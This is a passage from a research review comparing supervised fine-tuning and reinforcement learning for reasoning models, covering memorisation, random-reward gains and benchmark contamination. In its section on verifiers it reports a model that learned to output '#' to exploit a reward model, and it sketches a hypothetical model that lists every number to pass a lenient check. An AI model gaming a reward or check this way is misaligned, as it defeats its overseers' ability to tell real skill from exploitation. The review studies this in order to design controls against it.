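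For the instruction-tuned model, changing the data made far more difference than changing the loss. Hinted Decoding raised the mathematics score after SFT by 6.5 points, and replacing the SFT loss with IDFT then lowered it by 0.4 points. For the base model, the new data and the new loss each added a little under two points. DFT, which had worked well on shorter solutions, left the base model worse at mathematics than before training. A loss that limits the influence of unlikely tokens can evidently stop a model from learning an unfamiliar way of reasoning.

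No method preserved the instruction-tuned model's general score of 61.8. Zhang and colleagues improved on SFT and DPO but didn't compare their methods with RL on fresh rollouts, so their results don't show whether the methods close the gap with GRPO.

### Whether a reward is still needed

Hou and colleagues got their best data mostly from a model that had already been trained with RL on the same problems. SFT then copied what RL had found. This took more computation than RL alone and still required RL. On-policy SFT also depends on a reward, although Zhao and colleagues call it reward-free. A program checks every answer, and keeping the correct answers while discarding the rest amounts to giving a reward of 1 or 0. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) also treats correctness as the reward in SFT on filtered answers.

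This objection leaves three claims to judge separately: that the loss function matters, that the data matter, and that finding the data requires a reward.

The evidence suggests that the supervised loss does not itself prevent generalisation. Hou and colleagues matched RL's general average with that loss. *ROSS* (AllSpark Team, 2026) reports that SFT on data from RL improved a model more than further RL did. The team trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by RL, saved the rollouts and then fine-tuned the final model on passages from the successful ones. A second model, GLM-5.2, had selected the passages that were sound and useful. The mathematics average rose from 75.2 to 77.0 and the programming average from 42.1 to 44.2, while continued RL added only 0.2 points to each. SFT on all the successful rollouts in full raised mathematics to 76.0 but lowered programming to 40.8. The programming gain therefore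 depended on the selection of passages, which another model had made. The loss still has some influence, as IDFT's gains with the base model suggest, but less than its prominence in the debate implies.

The claim that data matter has much better support. With the same loss and the same number of right and wrong answers, Hou and colleagues got an average of 36.7 with data from one source and 43.7 with data from another. The choice of problems also matters. In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to name and locate objects in images. They called an example hard if the starting model failed it in all eight attempts. GRPO in effect skips such examples, but SFT trains on them. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, hard examples made up 13.5 per cent of the image classification data. Average accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images and descriptions was 57.6 per cent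 after ordinary SFT, 59.5 after GRPO and 62.1 after SFT without the hard examples. However, removing the hard examples lowered accuracy on familiar images from 93.7 to 91.4 per cent.

It is still unclear whether finding good data requires a reward. Lu and colleagues used existing labels as targets, none written by an RL-trained model, and used a correctness check only to choose the examples. This is good evidence that SFT can outperform RL with little help from a reward, but the task was naming objects in pictures, which does not require discovering a chain of reasoning first.

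For reasoning, the correctness of each final answer seems to matter surprisingly little. When Hou and colleagues replaced about 10,000 wrong rollouts with correct ones, the general average went from 43.7 to 43.4. Qwen3-32B rated the steps entirely or mostly correct in 91 per cent of a sample of wrong rollouts. Tian and colleagues found that wrong solutions transferred better than right ones. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics solutions by Qwen3-8B, and it averaged 66.2 on three general benchmarks after training on only wrong solutions and 51.4 after training on correct ones, with equal mathematics scores. Many of the "wrong" solutions may be sound, however, since a model that classified the errors put 71 per cent of them under "evaluation system", a label that suggests a fault in the checking.

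These results make a filter on final answers seem unnecessary, but the reward still affects the data because it shaped the habits that produce even the RL-trained model's wrong rollouts. A cleaner test would compare SFT on these rollouts with SFT on the same number from the base model before any RL. In the closest existing test, Zhang and colleagues found that SFT on the base model's own best answers raised mathematics scores by only 1.6 points and lowered general reasoning scores by 0.9. One round of sampling can supply only answers that the model already finds, whereas repeated rounds of reward and retraining can lead it to new ones.

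People could also write good solutions. The NuminaMath solutions that made Qwen3-14B worse are a poor test of this, because many of them are brief or skip steps. Hinted Decoding needs no RL on the student model, but its reference solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained by RL. In all the successful reasoning experiments here, a reward had shaped either the model that wrote the answers or the choice of which answers to keep.

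## Memorisation in models trained by reward

A model trained by reward can contain material it memorised during pre-training or SFT, and RL can make it draw on that material. If RL generalises, it might be expected to add little memorised material itself. This is also expected in theory, because a reward carries far less information about an answer than a written target does.

### The information in a reward

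A pass-or-fail reward has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit per rollout. If the model passes with probability p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

The entropy of a pass/fail reward is 1 bit when the model's probability of passing, p, is 0.5, about 0.47 bits when p is 0.1, and 0 when the model always passes or always fails. Eight rollouts on one problem therefore supply at most 8 bits. A written target of 500 tokens supplies 500 bits if each token carries one bit the model couldn't predict, which is more than 60 times as much.

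*LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, applies this argument to a whole training run. RL on 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 rollouts each supplies at most 320,000 bits. The company therefore expected a very small LoRA adapter to be enough, and an adapter with 3 million parameters learned as well as full fine-tuning. This result fits the argument but doesn't prove it, since a small adapter might also be enough if RL makes only a simple change to the model's behaviour.

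The argument is weaker when training makes many passes over a few prompts. An SFT target contains the same 500 bits on every pass, but RL samples new rollouts each time and receives new rewards. With eight rollouts per pass and at most one bit per reward, the ceiling reaches 504 bits after 63 passes. The real amount is usually much lower, but the final answer to a problem is also much shorter than 500 tokens. A model guessing blindly among the numbers from 1 to 1,000 would need about 1,000 guesses on average, or 125 passes with eight rollouts. The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports 60 small training runs on memorising a random number, in which supervised learning had the expected advantage. But a model that already gives the right answer one time in ten needs only about ten guesses. RL can therefore teach answers by heart when it makes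 many passes over few problems, most easily answers that the model already gets right some of the time.

The argument also limits only the information that the reward adds. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that the reward supplies less than one bit on a pass-or-fail task that takes a million tokens. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) examines why RL still works. A single bit can have a large effect if it leads the model to prefer one long solution, already stored in its weights, over another.

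### Copying in code-completion models

Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of whether RL leads to copying, reported in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*. They trained Gemini Nano-1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, using RL with a reward model. A reward model learns from examples of good and bad answers, so private data in those examples might reach the final model through the reward model's scores.

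Pappu and colleagues had a larger model write 6,554 short Python programs. In 1,489 of them, they inserted one of 100 invented file paths that looked like personal data, such as a folder with someone's full name. They trained a reward model on the programs and then used it to train a language model with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the language model directly on the same programs. They counted a program as memorised if the model completed it almost exactly and a control model that had never trained on these programs did not.

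| Use of the programs | Other programs memorised (%) | File paths reproduced (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6 | 50 |
| Training the reward model, followed by RL | 0.9 | 0 |

The reward model had learned its examples well, since it clearly separated good paths from bad ones, but the language model picked up almost none of the text. Pappu and colleagues also tried training the language model directly on preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. Gemma 2B, trained this way, memorised 18.2 per cent of the programs without file paths. Training directly on the text seems to have mattered more for memorisation than whether the text expressed a preference.

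The model could also have copied from the prompts used in RL. After 70 passes, it could complete fewer than 0.5 per cent of them from their first 50 tokens. The rate rose when the KL penalty was weaker. It stayed below 1 per cent with the larger Gemini Pro.

RL also left much of the earlier memorisation in place. Pappu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the programs, found 319 that it had memorised, and then ran RL on other data. Between 43 and 47 per cent of the 319 remained memorised, slightly less than the "majority of cases" reported in the abstract. For the file paths, the result depended on the KL penalty. Before RL, the model reproduced them in 54.8 per cent of completions. The rate was unchanged after RL with the strongest penalty, but fell to 46.8 per cent with a medium one and 12.6 per cent with the weakest. An RL model's closeness to its starting point helps to preserve useful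 abilities, and can therefore preserve memorised text as well.

### Training problems that resurface

*Extracting alignment data in open models* recovered RL data from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained from Qwen2.5 with PPO. The model reproduced some of its RL problems word for word, each followed by a chain of thought and the right answer. It also assigned many training problems a higher probability than the base model did, in some cases about 10⁻⁵ compared with 10⁻¹¹.

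This is surprising because PPO rewards answers and doesn't train the model to write the questions. The researchers don't settle on a cause. Rollouts may often restate the question, so rewarding them would also make its wording more probable. Alternatively, RL on mathematics may make all questions of this kind more probable. The comparison covered only training questions, so it can't separate this general effect from memorisation of particular questions. The study also gives no overall rate of copying for RL to compare with the figures of Pappu and colleagues.

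*From Representation to Readout* (2026) describes a better-controlled test. The researchers included 64 MATH500 problems among 640 prompts for GRPO and held out 64 others. They then tried to use the behaviour of the trained model, Qwen2-7B, to tell the two groups apart. SFT left a far stronger trace of the included problems than RL did. RL changed the model's loss on the reference answers, but the change was not specific to the problems it had trained on.

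RL can leave a faint trace of its training problems in a model's behaviour without storing a fixed answer to each. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) detects RL training prompts by comparing the model with its checkpoint from before RL, looking for changes in how often the model solves a prompt and in how it responds.

### Gains from random rewards

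The most serious doubts about RL's gains concern material that the model memorised before RL began. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several kinds of reward, some of which had nothing to do with correctness. The table shows the gain in percentage points.

| What earned a reward of 1 | MATH500 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
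| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Any answer, with a probability of 0.5 | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in a box, as the prompt asked | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, but on MATH500 they produced almost three quarters as much gain as correct rewards. On AIME25, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, correct rewards did clearly better, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little or got worse when trained with random or wrong rewards.

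Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to a habit the model already had. It wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65 per cent of its answers to MATH500, although it could not run the code. These answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. (The paper also gives 35.0 for the second figure, but only 28.0 fits the overall accuracy of 49.4 per cent.) With random rewards, the share of answers containing code rose to more than 90 per cent.

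To test whether code caused the improvement, the researchers made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". Its accuracy rose from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent without any RL. When they withheld the reward from answers that contained code, rewarding boxed answers no longer improved accuracy. However, rewarding wrong answers still improved accuracy on MATH500 by as much as before, so code can't be the whole explanation.

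Random rewards can strengthen a habit because GRPO limits each update, according to the February 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues. Without that limit, the upward and downward pushes on an answer should cancel out, because the advantages average zero. If a token starts with a probability of 0.85 and the margin is 20 per cent, the limit blocks further downward pushes once the probability falls below 0.68, but still allows upward ones. It would block upward pushes only above 1.02, which no probability can reach. The net effect is to raise the probability, so likely tokens tend to become more likely. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, random rewards no longer gave a reliable improvement, although some runs improved by chance.

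### Reconstructing the benchmark

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, accept that GRPO strengthens outputs that are already likely, but argue that in this case those outputs were memorised answers. They suspected contamination, meaning that test problems had appeared in the model's earlier training data. The MATH500 problems had been public for years, often with solutions.

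To check, they gave models only the beginning of each problem and had them continue it, as in a test of extractable memorisation. One problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B correctly completed the question, which is about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B wrote a different question. The next table gives the percentage of problems for which each model exactly reproduced the last 40 per cent of the text.

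| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME24 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME25 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent of the truncated MATH500 problems, compared with 2.0 per cent of those from LiveMathBench. A model can't calculate the answer to a question whose second half is missing, so this is strong evidence that it had seen many of the older problems. The newer benchmarks are the control, because a model that was just good at guessing how mathematics problems end would have reconstructed some of their problems too.

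Wu and colleagues found similar signs in Qwen3. Much of the research on SFT and RL uses Qwen models and tests them on MATH500 or AIME24. Contamination makes a high score on these benchmarks weak evidence that a model can solve new problems. It doesn't automatically favour RL over SFT, since both models start with the same memorised material.

### Fresh arithmetic problems

If random rewards only help a model recall stored answers, they should fail on problems that didn't exist when the model was first trained. Wu and colleagues used a program to generate RandomCalculation, a collection of arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps, using whole numbers up to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and held back 300 for validation.

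The answers often have many decimal places, so a pass-or-fail reward would almost always be zero. They instead gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and a correct answer b,

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 50, an answer of 50.2 earns about 0.90 and an answer of 60 earns 0.40.

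With correct rewards, Qwen's score rose steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Llama 3.1 8B also needed correct rewards to improve, though its score never passed the original Llama model's best of 16.

This shows that correct rewards can teach a skill that carries over to new problems of the same kind. It is less decisive against Shao and colleagues' explanation, because RandomCalculation is not just a newer version of MATH500 but a different kind of task. Writing Python may help a model organise a word problem, but it can't make long decimal calculations accurate unless the model can run the code. The habit could therefore help on MATH500 without helping on RandomCalculation. New word problems are a better test, and the small gains on AIME25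 suggest that contamination accounts for much of the effect on the older benchmarks.

Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on questions in the official chat format, which they had not learned to use. Much of the apparent gain from RL only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B up to the accuracy it already had without that format. Shao and colleagues also found the model very sensitive to its prompt, and even irrelevant placeholder text could raise its score.

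Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both accounts in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They report similar gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which contamination of Qwen can't explain. They also calculate that the bias from GRPO's limit is too small for a model to learn anything from it directly. In their analysis, the limit makes answers less varied, which by itself doesn't guarantee better performance. Contamination is well established for Qwen2.5 on MATH500, but it may not be the only reason random rewards can raise scores.

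### Inside a contaminated model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As training with wrong rewards went on, the perplexity of the correct answers to MATH500 fell, while the perplexity of the full text, including the question, rose. The model became better at predicting the answers but worse at predicting the text around them. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose.

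Yan and colleagues then restored parts of the trained model to their state before RL. They focused on questions the model had got wrong before RL and right afterwards, which they treated as leaked. On such questions from MATH500, restoring some of the weights in layers 18 to 20 lowered accuracy from 98 to 86 per cent, and restoring layers 21 and 22 lowered it by 6 points. On LiveMathBench, accuracy stayed at 70 per cent whichever layers they restored. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the recall of stored answers and that the later layers adapt to it.

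The evidence for a special recall mechanism is suggestive, but the choice of questions weakens it. A model can start getting a question right because it has learned to finish its answers, and this would also count as leakage. Yan and colleagues also treat MinervaMath as contaminated and report that restoring layers 18 to 20 lowers the score on it by 16 points. But in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct only one of the benchmark's 272 problems. The layers may therefore matter for gains unrelated to memorised problems.

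A more selective experiment gives a rough idea of the effect's size. Yan and colleagues trained a detector for signs of recall and weakened 50 neurons in layer 19 only when it fired. The detector fired on 79 of 128 MATH500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and on none of the 100 LiveMathBench questions. Weakening the neurons undid 19 of the 128 gains, about 15 per cent. The remaining gains may depend on other neurons, or may not come from recall.

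### Recall and exploiting the verifier

A model trained by RL can also fail to learn the intended rule by exploiting a flaw in the reward, without recalling anything. In one run by Pappu and colleagues with a weak KL penalty, the model came to answer every prompt with "#", the symbol that begins a comment in Python. Comments made up 40 to 50 per cent of the lines in the data from which the researchers had drawn the good examples. The reward model had probably learned to give comments a high score, and "#" was the shortest way to get one.

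This is harder to notice than recall, because an exploit can work on problems the model has never seen. Suppose the verifier for Roger's tennis balls accepts any response that contains the correct answer, 11. A model that lists every number from 1 to 100 earns the reward, and still earns it when the numbers in the problem change and the answer becomes 19. It would therefore pass the usual test for generalisation, which is to change the problem. The table compares three imaginary models.

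| Model | Original problem, same verifier | Changed problem, same verifier | Original problem, strict check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls "11" | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Lists every number | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Calculates | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Researchers can expose recall by changing the problem, but they need to change the check to expose a model that exploits it. A researcher who does only one of these can mistake the other failure for reasoning. The contamination studies mostly concern recall, but the boxed-answer reward used by Shao and colleagues shows how closely recall and exploiting the check can be related. The model was rewarded only for the form of its answer, and its accuracy still rose because it already had useful abilities or memories to draw on.

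### Controls for a claim about RL

The random-reward case suggests several controls for any claim that RL has taught a model to generalise. Each addresses an explanation for a higher score other than generalisation.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The model saw the test problems in pre-training | Newly written or generated problems, and a reconstruction test on the old ones |
| Almost any reward would have raised the score | Runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone |
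| The effect is peculiar to one family of models | The same experiment on another family |
| The base model's score was too low | Scores for the base model in several prompt formats |
| The model learned its RL problems by heart | Altered training problems, compared with matched unseen ones |
| The model exploits the verifier | A different check, and people reading a sample of answers |

Wu and colleagues recommend using uncontaminated benchmarks and several model families. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* also recommends runs with random or wrong rewards as a routine control. On MATH500, correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 7.7 points more than random ones did, so at most about a quarter of the gain depended on the rewards being correct.

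That subtraction is only a rough guide, because correct rewards may produce the same points in a different way. Shao and colleagues saw a sign of this in the model's use of code, which at first rose under correct rewards too, but then declined as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language.
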